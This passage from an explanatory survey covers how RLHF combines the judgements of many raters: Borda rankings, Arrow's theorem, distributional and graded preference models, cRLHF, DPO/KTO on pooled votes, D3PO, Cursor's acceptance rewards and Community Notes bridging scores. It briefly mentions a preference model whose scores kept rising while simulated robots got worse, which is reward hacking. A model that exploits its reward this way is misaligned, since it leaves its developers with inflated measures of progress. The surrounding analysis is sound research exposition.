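Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine an AI assistant that helps American school students apply to college and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay. Suppose that 80% of users are well off and lose one point of usefulness from reading about the grant, while the 20% with low incomes gain 20 points. Mentioning it raises average usefulness by $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$ points. But in a pairwise comparison 80% vote to leave it out, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the answer without it a reward 1.39 higher. The votes and the reward would be the same if the low-income students gained 200 points.

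Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two answers, standard preference learning ranks them by their Borda count. This voting rule gives each option a point for every other option that a voter ranks below it, then adds up the points. Equivalently, it ranks options by their average share of the vote in comparisons with the others.

The reason lies in how training fits the rewards. When the fit is as good as possible, the wins that the model predicts for each answer $a$ match its actual wins:

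$$\sum_b \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}} = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who choose $a$ over $b$. The left side grows as $r(a)$ grows, so an answer with a higher average share of the vote must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a preference model that can give any answer any reward.

Borda counts favour options that many people find acceptable. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people like blue best, then red, then green, while two like red best, then green, then blue. Red wins by 7 points to 6, although a majority prefers blue to both other colours. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this tendency may partly explain why models give answers that feel like a "safe average".

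Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average usefulness when people's tastes vary in the same way for every answer. This condition fails in the Pell Grant example because tastes vary far more about the answer that mentions the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that learns only from comparisons between answers can always recover the average ranking.

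Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much usefulness can be lost this way. They assume that people choose more consistently when they care more, so a large number of votes gives some information about how strongly people feel. The number $\beta$ describes how consistent they are. If each person makes one comparison, then for any method there is some population in which it achieves only about $2/\beta$ of the best possible average usefulness. With $\beta = 10$, that is a fifth. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a majority of comparisons, achieves the best possible guarantee. Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee, which the penalty for drifting from the starting model can make exponentially worse. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how much a typical group of users loses.

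### Three rules on one table

Suppose ten patients on warfarin rate three replies about ibuprofen, all medically correct, on a scale from 0 to 10. The brief reply gives only the warning, the standard one adds the reason, and the full one also lists alternatives and signs of bleeding. Six of the patients have taken warfarin for years and four have just started.

| Reply | Six experienced patients | Four new patients | Average score | Borda points | Score from the worst-off group |
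|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 7 | 1 | 4.6 | **12** | 1 |
| Standard | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 10 | **5** |
| Full | 4 | 10 | **6.4** | 8 | 4 |

Each rule selects a different reply. The full reply has the highest average because new patients score it so highly. The brief reply wins under Borda, which uses only the order of each patient's scores, because six of the ten patients put it first. The worst-off-group rule selects the standard reply because its lowest group score is higher than any other reply's.

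Averaging is the natural choice if people's scores are comparable, but one patient's 7 may mean the same as another's 5, and standardising the scores can remove real differences in how much people care. Averaging also gives more influence to anyone who exaggerates, although voters can gain from misreporting under the Borda count too. The Borda count uses only the order in which each person ranks the replies, so it doesn't require comparable scales. But because it ignores how strongly people prefer one reply to another, it can select a reply that is nearly useless to a minority.

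The worst-off-group rule protects minorities, but it sometimes causes large losses for other groups. If the standard reply is chosen over the full one, the experienced patients gain 12 points in total and the new patients lose 20. A small group with extreme demands could make results worse for everyone else in the same way. The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups, since splitting one can create a new worst-off group.

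*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to train a model by this rule. The method uses expectation-maximization (EM) to sort the feedback into groups and fits a preference model to each. It then trains the policy to raise the lowest expected reward among the groups. In one experiment, most simulated users wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A policy trained with a single preference model for all users wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. The paper also proves that the minimum mismatch between a single reward and a group's own preferences grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

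Their method takes a lot of computation because it needs several preference models, and *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable. Bradley–Terry rewards also have no fixed zero, so developers have to decide how to align the groups' scales before they can say which group is worst off.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings can have every property that seems fair. His theorem covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking without cycles. If such a rule ranks A above B whenever everyone does, and its ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, then it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

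Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which two thirds of raters prefer the first response to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. To match each majority, a preference model needs a reward gap of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, but the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. The model's best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% split for each pair.

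Borda avoids cycles but breaks the condition that only the rankings of A and B should decide between them. Suppose the developer adds a reworded copy of the standard reply, which all ten patients rank just below the original. The brief reply now gets 18 points and the standard one 20, so the winner changes, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the mix of answers that a developer happens to compare can affect which one gets the highest reward.

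*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and correctly concludes that any rule meeting Arrow's conditions must give all authority to a single person. Group feedback can still be useful, because a developer can give up one condition, as the Borda count does. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points to a large literature on what weaker conditions allow. The theorem doesn't apply to choices between two options, or to rules that use strength of preference. An average of comparable scores meets all of Arrow's conditions, since adding a copy of one reply doesn't change the scores of the others. The theorem is also no reason to avoid combining votes on a factual question, where the aim is accuracy.

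Preference models can fail even unanimity, the mildest of Arrow's conditions, for a different reason. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) studies models that must score answers using a limited set of features and so can't score each one separately. Training can then give B a higher reward than A although every voter prefers A. This can happen when A and B are nearly identical and the voters disagree about most other pairs, because the disputed comparisons then affect the features' weights more than the one unanimous comparison does. More flexible models can fail in the same way if their complexity is limited. The researchers restored unanimity for the simplest models in an idealised case where the training comparisons evenly covered every direction in which answers can differ, so choosing comparisons carefully may help.

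### Keeping the spread of opinion

Instead of reducing opinions to one number immediately, a preference model can predict how they are distributed. The method that gives *Distributional Preference Learning* its name does this from ordinary pairwise votes. One version gives each answer a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and predicts that a rater will choose $a$ over $b$ with probability

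$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives each answer a probability for each of several score levels. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the data, such as the rater's income or instructions, affects the votes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They hid which instruction each rater had followed. In the version with means and standard deviations, differences between the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The lower combined figure showed that the method had detected the conflict between the two instructions, even though they were hidden.

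They then used the spread to make the preference model cautious, scoring each reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution. They tested it on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary preference model scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25% of these prompts, and the cautious model with score levels did so for 13%. On harmless questions, the cautious model chose the more helpful reply 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Without the caution, the same model preferred the harmful reply for 32% of the trick prompts, which was worse than the ordinary model, so predicting a distribution helps only if the developer then uses the spread.

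*Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* (2024) applies a similar approach to the opinions of a whole population. Its preference model predicts what share of people would put a reply in each category, and a Bayesian update adjusts the shares when preferences change. The training penalty measures how far probability would have to move between categories for the prediction to match the real distribution. But the policy then learns from the expected reward, which hides disagreement just as averaging the psychiatrists' scores did, so only the developer can see it, in the preference model's predictions.

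Graded feedback keeps more information from each rater. In 2025, *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* proposed letting people answer "slightly better" or "tied" and turning these answers into percentages. "Slightly better" might become 60%, which trains the preference model to give that reply a 60% chance of being chosen, equivalent to a reward gap of 0.41. A tie becomes 50%, whereas forcing someone to choose between two equally good replies would add a random vote to the data. In the experiments, finer grades produced better preference models, and so did including some tied pairs. The theory requires the percentages to match, on average, the share of people who would prefer each reply.

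Grades can also capture some of the strength of preference that plain votes lose. In the Pell Grant example, suppose the well-off 80% call the version without the grant "slightly better", which counts as 60%, and the other 20% call it "much worse", which counts as 0%. The combined score for leaving the grant out is $0.8 \times 60\% = 48\%$, so the preference model scores the version that mentions it slightly higher. But the scale ends at "much worse", so a student whose place at college depends on the grant can't express a stronger preference than that.

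Both distributional and graded feedback change what the preference model learns to predict, but neither removes it.

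## Fine-tuning directly on a group's ratings

A developer can combine several raters' judgements of an output into one score and use that score directly as the reward, without a separate preference model. Wong and Tan tried this on programming in 2025, with a method they call cRLHF.

### Marking code line by line

In cRLHF, the policy writes programs to solve a described problem, and several raters mark every line as correct or wrong. The log-odds rule from the previous section turns the marks on each line into a probability that the line is correct. A line counts as correct if its probability is above a threshold, which Wong and Tan set at 0.5. The program's reward is the share of its lines that count as correct, and PPO tunes the policy to earn higher rewards.

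Wong and Tan illustrate the task with a faulty program for finding the highest common factor of two numbers, and with three raters who have the same reliabilities as Ann, Ben and Carl. The votes below are invented.

| Line | Ann (0.6) | Ben (0.8) | Carl (0.3) | Probability correct | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `def hcf(a, b):` | Correct | Correct | Correct | 72% | Correct |
| `while b != 0:` | Correct | Correct | Correct | 72% | Correct |
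| `c = a` | Correct | Wrong | Correct | 14% | Wrong |
| `b = a % b` | Correct | Correct | Wrong | 93% | Correct |
| `a = b` | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | 7% | Wrong |
| `return a` | Correct | Correct | Correct | 72% | Correct |

A working version would store the old value of `b` in `c` and later copy it into `a`. This one stores the wrong number and never uses it, so the loop always ends with both numbers at zero. Given 12 and 8, the program returns 0 instead of 4.

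Pooling the votes identifies both faulty lines, although Ann misses one and Carl misses both. But four of the six lines count as correct, so a program that never works gets a reward of 0.67. Adding four more harmless lines would raise that to 0.8. The share of correct parts is a sensible score for something like a list of facts, where one error leaves the rest useful, but one wrong line in a program can make all the others worthless.

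### Updating the raters' reliabilities

cRLHF estimates each rater's reliability from check questions, which made up the first 19 questions in the experiment. After each answer, it updates the reliability $p$ by

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = \operatorname{logit}(p) \pm \lambda \operatorname{logit}(\bar{p})$$

with a plus sign if the rater was right and a minus sign if not. Here $\bar{p}$ is how certain the system is of the reference answer, and $\lambda$, which sets the size of the step, was 1.

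Wong and Tan set $\bar{p}$ to 1 for check questions because their answers are known. The logit of 1 is infinite, so a single right answer would give a rater a reliability of exactly 1, and a single wrong answer would give 0. For a rater with one of each, the formula would subtract infinity from infinity, which is undefined. The experiment must have used some other rule. The text mentions a "constant step size", and in the illustration the reliabilities of all three raters move by 0.1, which the formula can't produce with any single value of $\bar{p}$.

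Capping the certainty would make the rule computable but not accurate. Suppose $\bar{p}$ is 0.6, so that each right answer multiplies a rater's odds by 1.5 and each wrong one divides them by 1.5. A rater who starts with a reliability of 0.5 and gets 13 of 19 questions right ends at 0.94, although they were right only 68% of the time. After 100 questions at about that rate, their reliability would be almost 1. The rule measures how sure we can be that a rater beats chance, not how often they are right. The share of answers they got right would be a better estimate, with a few imaginary right and wrong answers added to avoid values of 0 and 1.

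On ordinary questions, cRLHF compares each rater with a pooled verdict that includes the rater's own vote, so a rater who gains a large weight early tends to keep it. Wong and Tan also sketch a method that fits all the weights at once and penalises large ones to keep them finite, but they did not test it.

### What the cRLHF experiment supports

For each of 17 open models, Wong and Tan chose 15 problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and had the model write several programs per problem (the paper gives the number as both ten and four). Ten students, ranging from beginners to experts, marked the programs as coursework. Wong and Tan then tuned each model on its own programs and tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems with automatic tests. The main measure, pass@1, is the chance that a single program passes all the tests for its problem.

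| Change in pass@1 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models (percentage points) | +0.17 | +0.18 |
| Models that rose, stayed the same, fell | 8, 6, 3 | 9, 5, 3 |
| InCoder-6B alone | +1.6 | +1.7 |
| Average of the other 16 | +0.08 | +0.09 |

These gains are tiny. HumanEval has 164 problems, so 0.17 points is less than a third of one problem. Wong and Tan estimated pass@1 from 100 programs per problem, so the standard error is up to 0.3 points for a model that succeeds 20% of the time. Fourteen of the 17 changes on HumanEval were 0.4 points or less and could easily be chance. They tried to rule out chance by averaging the gains within groups of similarly sized models, but that doesn't test for chance, and they give no margins of error.

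InCoder-6B probably did improve, and it accounts for more than half of the total gain on each benchmark. But Wong and Tan mention that InCoder models may need a hint about which programming language to use, and that their uniform set-up didn't include one. Tuning may therefore have taught the model little more than to write Python.

The experiment compares each model only with itself before tuning. It includes no models trained on majority votes, one student's marks or a preference model's scores, so the results can't show whether pooling, weighting or direct training made any difference. The lack of a comparison with training on unit test results is an even more important omission. The researchers already had the correct answers for the programs that the students marked, and running a program against tests gives a reward with almost no effort. To improve on this, a crowd's ratings would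 have to capture something that tests miss, such as whether the code is readable, and HumanEval and MBPP don't measure that.

The experiment shows that a developer can run PPO on a crowd's line marks without obvious harm, and perhaps with a slight benefit. Wong and Tan attribute the modest gains partly to the small amount of feedback. They may be right, since each model had at most 150 rated programs to learn from.

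### Comparing two versions of the policy

Instead of scoring outputs, people can compare a policy with a slightly altered copy of itself. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, turned this idea into an algorithm. Each update has five steps:

1. Shift the policy's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, a small distance in a random direction.
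2. Have the original and the shifted policy attempt the task many times, and pair up their attempts.
3. Ask a panel of evaluators which attempt in each pair is better.
4. Convert the share $p$ who prefer the shifted policy's attempt into a difference in reward, and average the differences over all the pairs.
5. Move the parameters in the random direction if the average is positive, and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The larger the average, the larger the step.

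If evaluators choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in reward for a pair is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The whole update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{d}{\mu}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)v$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $d$ is how many there are, $v$ is the random direction, $\mu$ is the size of the shift, $N$ is the number of pairs and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. Suppose the panel prefers the shifted policy's attempt by 60%, 45% and 70% in three pairs. The differences are 0.41, −0.20 and 0.85, and their average is 0.35, so the policy moves towards the shifted version.

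The method needs a group because one person's vote gives a share of 0 or 1, which the formula would turn into an infinite difference. The algorithm also trims shares that are too close to 0 or 1. A panel's split shows how much better one attempt is if its members all want the same thing and differ only by random error. When they want different things, the method misses this, as a preference model does, and in the Pell Grant example it would learn to leave the grant out.

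Zhang and Ying prove that the policy approaches a point where no small change to its parameters would improve it noticeably, though a much better policy could exist with very different parameters. They assume that the developer knows the formula that links rewards to choices, and that the policy's average reward changes smoothly with its parameters. They also give an upper limit on the number of human judgements required, which grows with the eighth power of the number of parameters, so doubling the size of the policy multiplies the limit by about 256. The number actually required may be far lower, but the guarantee has no practical value for a language model with billions of parameters.

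The experiments used a grid of 25 squares with random rewards and penalties. An agent took 20 steps, and each move had a 40% chance of going in the opposite direction. For every update, 1,000 simulated evaluators compared each of 1,000 pairs of journeys. The final policy earned 1.94 on average, compared with 1.80 for PPO with a preference model and 1.71 for a version of DPO that keeps collecting new comparisons. Ordinary DPO scored −4.13. Each figure has a margin of 0.09, so the lead over the preference model is small.

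At five seconds each, the million comparisons needed for one update would take real people almost 1,400 hours. In a further test with different simulated evaluators, panels of 100 did about as well as panels of 1,000, although progress was less steady. The advantage over DPO may also disappear for text. DPO's formula doesn't hold when the same action can lead to different results, as it could on the grid. When a language model writes an answer, each word it chooses is simply added to the text, so the formula still holds.

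A later version, *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025), needs less information from the raters. It records only which policy wins most comparisons, then changes the policy by an amount that doesn't depend on the margin. The developer no longer has to know exactly how rewards translate into choices, only that people are more likely to choose the better attempt. Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, with one computer-generated comparison per update.

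| Average return | Cheetah, choices follow Bradley–Terry | Cheetah, choices follow another formula | Hopper, choices follow Bradley–Terry | Hopper, choices follow another formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority only (Sign-SZPO) | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Size of the difference (2024 method) | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| DPO with new comparisons | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Preference model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

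The majority version performed almost as well when choices stopped following the expected formula. The preference model did very badly on both robots. The scores it gave the policy kept rising while the robots became worse than they were at the start. But a preference model usually learns from thousands of comparisons before policy training begins, so receiving only one per update may have put it at an unusual disadvantage. Neither method was tested with human evaluators in its own paper.

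### Pooled votes in DPO and KTO

Developers who want to train a language model on a group's votes have a more practical option in DPO, which can use the same ratings repeatedly. To use pooled votes, let $q$ be the strength of the group's support for answer A over answer B, and minimise

$$-q\log\sigma(h) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-h)$$

$$h = \beta\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}$$

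where $\sigma(h) = 1/(1+e^{-h})$, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The best value of $h$ is $\ln(q/(1-q))$. What the policy learns therefore depends on how the developer turns votes into $q$. Suppose three pharmacists, each right 80% of the time and with independent errors, vote two to one for A.

| How the votes become a label | $q$ | Best value of $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 0.67 | 0.69 |
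| Log-odds rule | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Majority verdict | 1 | No limit |

Using the share of votes is the same as entering the three votes as three separate comparisons. This works well for matters of preference, where the one dissenting view is as valid as the others. The log-odds rule is better suited to questions with a right answer, because two reliable votes for A and one against make the probability that A is correct higher than two-thirds.

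When only the majority verdict is recorded, a two-to-one vote trains the policy exactly as a unanimous one would. DPO then keeps pushing the answers' probabilities apart for as long as training continues. Even the lowest target in the table, an $h$ of 0.69, is a large change. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it multiplies the starting model's ratio of A's probability to B's by about 1,000.

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which other researchers introduced in 2024, doesn't need pairs. Each answer only has a label of good or bad. KTO measures how much likelier the policy has become to write the answer, compared with how far the policy has drifted in general:

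$$g = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - z\right)$$

Here $z$ is the average drift. Training tries to raise $\sigma(g)$ for good answers and $\sigma(-g)$ for bad ones. If the group thinks an answer has a probability $q$ of being good, the developer can enter it under both labels, with weights $q$ and $1-q$. The two terms add up to

$$q\,\sigma(g) + (1-q)\,\sigma(-g) = (1-q) + (2q-1)\,\sigma(g)$$

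Training makes an answer more likely if $q$ is above one half and less likely if $q$ is below it, while an even split has no effect. The answer that Ann, Ben and Carl judged 14% likely to be correct would count as bad, with 72% of the weight of a unanimous vote. Unlike DPO, KTO has no target at which it stops adjusting the model, so the margin of the vote affects only the strength of the adjustment.

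Single labels are easier to collect than comparisons. A thumbs-up in a chat window is enough, and a hundred users can each rate a different answer. But labels, unlike comparisons, depend on how strict each rater is. In image generation, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a model that Li and colleagues trained on good and bad labels for individual images. This training worked better than both imitating good examples and using a version of DPO.

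### Image models without a preference model

The best evidence that direct training can work with human raters comes from image generation. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) adapts DPO to diffusion models, which start with random noise and gradually remove it to produce a picture. Applying DPO to the whole process at once would have taken more than 100 gigabytes of graphics memory, so the paper's method, D3PO, applies it to each of 20 steps separately.

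People can't judge half-finished images, so they compare only the final ones. D3PO assumes that every step towards the preferred image was better than the matching step towards the other. This assumption must sometimes be false, because later steps can make up for a poor early one. But it turns one human choice into 20 training examples, and the errors should partly cancel out over many images.

In one test, the researchers gave the model 4,000 prompts in each of ten rounds and generated two images per prompt. Sixteen people chose the image that matched the prompt better. Five other people then compared the results for 300 prompts.

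| Training | Share of human preferences |
|---|---|
| D3PO | 55.7% |
| Weighting images by a preference model's scores | 18.7% |
| None | 14.7% |
| Imitating the preferred images | 11.0% |

D3PO beat the method in the third row from the bottom, which weights images by a preference model's scores. This suggests that a preference model isn't necessary for this task, although reinforcement learning makes stronger use of such a model than weighting does. Yang and colleagues compared D3PO with reinforcement learning on goals that a computer can score, such as file size. D3PO did almost as well, even though it was trained only on which image scored higher, while the competing methods were trained on the scores themselves.

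They also used it to reduce deformed hands and bodies. People picked out the deformed images among seven for the same prompt, and the researchers treated every other image as better than each deformed one. If three of the seven are deformed, seven quick labels produce 12 training pairs. The share of normal hands rose over five rounds of 1,000 images.

Yang and colleagues show with D3PO that direct training works with several raters, but they describe no rule for combining votes on the same image during training. To make images safer, they had one person label the images and another check the labels, because they expected people to agree. A panel whose members disagree on principle would still need one of the aggregation rules from the previous section before D3PO could use its votes.

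### When users' acceptance is the reward

Some companies get ratings from people who are already using their product. This works well for code completion, where a programmer's choice to accept a suggestion or not serves as a rating. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) explains that tests are rarely a practical reward for code completion, because a suggestion is often a fragment that can't run on its own.

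Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor used this signal in 2025. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

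$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should stay silent whenever the chance is below 25%. Cursor's developers could have trained a separate model to predict acceptance and hide weak suggestions, as they believe an early version of GitHub Copilot did. They preferred to teach the policy not to make such suggestions in the first place.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$) with fewer interruptions.

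This form of reinforcement learning needs users' reactions to the current policy, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions. Each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new version could come out every five hours. In a comparison on live users, 2.28% more of its edits stayed in the code and 3.13% fewer users sent a dissatisfied reply. Users' reactions are a noisy signal, and the developers need large batches of them to make progress.

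Smaller projects have copied the idea. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds, even if the suggestion is good and the user is still reading it. The developers of Zed, another editor, were testing DPO for their suggestions in 2026, according to *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up*. Other companies use acceptance only to evaluate the finished model. *Mellum* (2025) describes a completion model that the software company JetBrains tuned with DPO, and JetBrains tracks the model's acceptance rate in use.

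GitHub also reserves acceptance for testing. *The road to better completions* warns that focusing on acceptance rate can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so GitHub also measures how much accepted text programmers keep. To train its model that suggests the next edit, GitHub used a large AI model to grade suggestions against written criteria, which let it include code for which nobody had recorded the right edit. The November 2025 release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, very close to Cursor's figures. The comparison is rough because the two products started from different models and GitHub also changed its data and prompts, but it gives no sign that training directly on acceptance works much better than using a good automatic grader.

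Only one person sees each Cursor suggestion, so Cursor combines feedback from different people only during training, when the updates average over many users. Each suggestion counts once, so someone who programs all day has more influence than someone who programs for an hour a week. The method also depends on users who can tell good work from bad. A programmer is usually qualified to judge the next line of code, but a patient who takes warfarin is usually not qualified to judge advice about ibuprofen.

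### What direct training costs

If three raters each spend two minutes on each of 100,000 outputs, the rating takes 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. At $150 an hour, the top rate for professional raters, it costs $1.5 million. Yet 100,000 outputs isn't a large number for reinforcement learning. GRPO would generate that many by sampling eight answers to each of 12,500 questions.

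The same raters would need 500 hours to judge 5,000 outputs for training a preference model, which could then score any number of new answers. Whether 5,000 is enough depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues' model learned a writing style from that many comparisons, but medical advice is probably harder to learn.

| Method | What people judge | New judgements needed as the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
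| cRLHF with PPO | Every line of a program | Yes |
| Zhang and Ying's methods | Attempts by two versions of the policy | Yes, for every update |
| DPO on pooled votes | Pairs of answers | No, but old pairs become less relevant |
| KTO on pooled votes | Single answers | No, but old labels become less relevant |
| Training on acceptance | Suggestions they see while working | Yes, but users supply them free |

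Direct training therefore makes most sense when a judgement takes seconds or when people give it in the course of ordinary use. At ten seconds a pair, judging each of the 40,000 pairs in D3PO's ten rounds once would take about 111 hours. Cursor's Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Even if only one request in a hundred led to a visible suggestion, users would judge 100,000 suggestions in 36 minutes.

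Where experts need minutes for each answer, DPO and KTO are the only affordable forms of direct training, because the developer pays for a set of ratings once. The model can still generalise from those ratings. For example, a medical model that learns to warn against taking ibuprofen with warfarin may also become more careful about naproxen, a similar painkiller. But the developer can't train it on the pharmacists' judgements of its answers to a thousand new questions about painkillers unless the pharmacists read every answer.

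A preference model can do that, and *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* adds that developers can reuse it in later rounds of training. They can also test it on ratings it wasn't trained on before it influences the policy. DPO keeps part of this ability, because comparing the tuned policy's probabilities with the starting model's gives a score for any answer. But those scores come from the policy itself, so they are a poor check on its mistakes.

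However, a preference model can be wrong in ways that direct training avoids, as it was for the simulated robots. The safest way to choose is to train both ways on the same ratings and compare the results. Kreutzer and colleagues did this for translation, and the preference model produced about twice the improvement. No one has yet published a comparison like this for cRLHF, so a developer with a few thousand expert ratings has little reason to choose it over a preference model or DPO.

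## Communities as raters: Community Notes and scientific citations

In some communities, many people publicly judge the same item for their own reasons, whereas only the programmer who receives a Cursor suggestion judges it. Two of these communities have become sources of training data: the volunteers who rate fact-checking notes on the social network X, and the scientists who cite one another's papers. Separate research groups proposed training AI models on each community's judgments, and both called their method reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF).

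### How the bridging score works

Community Notes lets volunteers attach short, sourced corrections to misleading posts on X. One contributor writes a note, and others rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the note to everyone only if its score passes a threshold. An early version of the programme, then called Birdwatch, required 84% of a note's ratings to be favourable. Under that rule, a large group with a shared belief could get a misleading note approved. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) introduced a bridging score instead, which rises when people who usually disagree approve of the same note.

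The score comes from a formula that predicts how each rater will rate each note:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\hat r_{un}$ is the predicted rating of note $n$ by rater $u$, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The overall mean is $\mu$, the rater's tendency to be generous or harsh is $i_u$, and the viewpoints of the rater and the note are $f_u$ and $f_n$. The bridging score, $i_n$, measures how much people like the note beyond what their generosity and viewpoints would predict.

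The algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints from their ratings alone. It adjusts all the numbers together until the predictions fit the ratings, which gives people who tend to like the same notes similar estimated viewpoints. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) report that these viewpoints closely match the political left and right.

Suppose eight of every ten raters belong to one camp, with a viewpoint of +1, and two belong to the other, with a viewpoint of −1. For simplicity, this example leaves out the mean, the raters' tendencies and regularisation (a penalty on large values). If only the larger camp approves of a note, the formula fits when $i_n + f_n = 1$ and $i_n - f_n = 0$, so $f_n$ and the note's score, $i_n$, are both 0.5. If 70% of each camp approves, both sums must equal 0.7, so $f_n$ is 0 and the score is 0.7.

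| Who approves of the note | Average rating | Note's viewpoint | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the larger camp, none of the smaller | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 70% of each camp | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 45% of each camp | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

In this simple case, the score is halfway between the two camps' approval rates, however many people each camp has. The partisan note has the highest average rating but scores lower than the note that 70% of each camp approves. It still scores higher than the note that 45% of each camp approves, so the formula alone doesn't keep partisan notes out. X also needs a high threshold, and R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes a further filter that holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised.

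Regularisation makes the score cautious about notes with few ratings. Suppose $n$ people rate a note, with the same average of 0.7 in both camps, and the algorithm adds a penalty of $\lambda i_n^2$ to the squared errors of its predictions. The best-fitting score is then

$$i_n = 0.7 \times \frac{n}{n+\lambda}$$

If $\lambda$ is 5, five ratings give a score of 0.35 and fifty give 0.64. A late note on an obscure post can therefore fail even if nearly everyone who reads it approves.

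Wojcik and colleagues tested the score in survey experiments on representative samples of Twitter users. Notes that the algorithm selected changed people's beliefs about misleading claims roughly as much as professional fact-checks do, and people across the political spectrum found them helpful. Some evidence also suggests that the notes are accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside check of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, which found 97% entirely accurate.

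Caution also has drawbacks. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that once the formula has accounted for viewpoint, it gives careful and careless raters equal influence over a note's score. This slows down decisions, so they propose estimating how sensitive each rater is to quality, much as log-odds weighting accounts for reliability.

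The formula learns a separate score for each note from that note's ratings and doesn't use the text. It therefore can't score a new draft, so it isn't a preference model, even though it predicts ratings. To use it as a reward, a developer would have to wait for people to rate every note the policy writes during training.

### The proposal to train on the ratings

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), including members of X's Community Notes team, proposed a way round this delay. Both people and language models would write notes, but only people would rate them. The ratings would then be used to train better note-writing models.

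Their version of RLCF keeps a preference model but has it predict how various types of user would rate a draft. The developer would combine these predicted ratings into an expected bridging score and use it as the reward.

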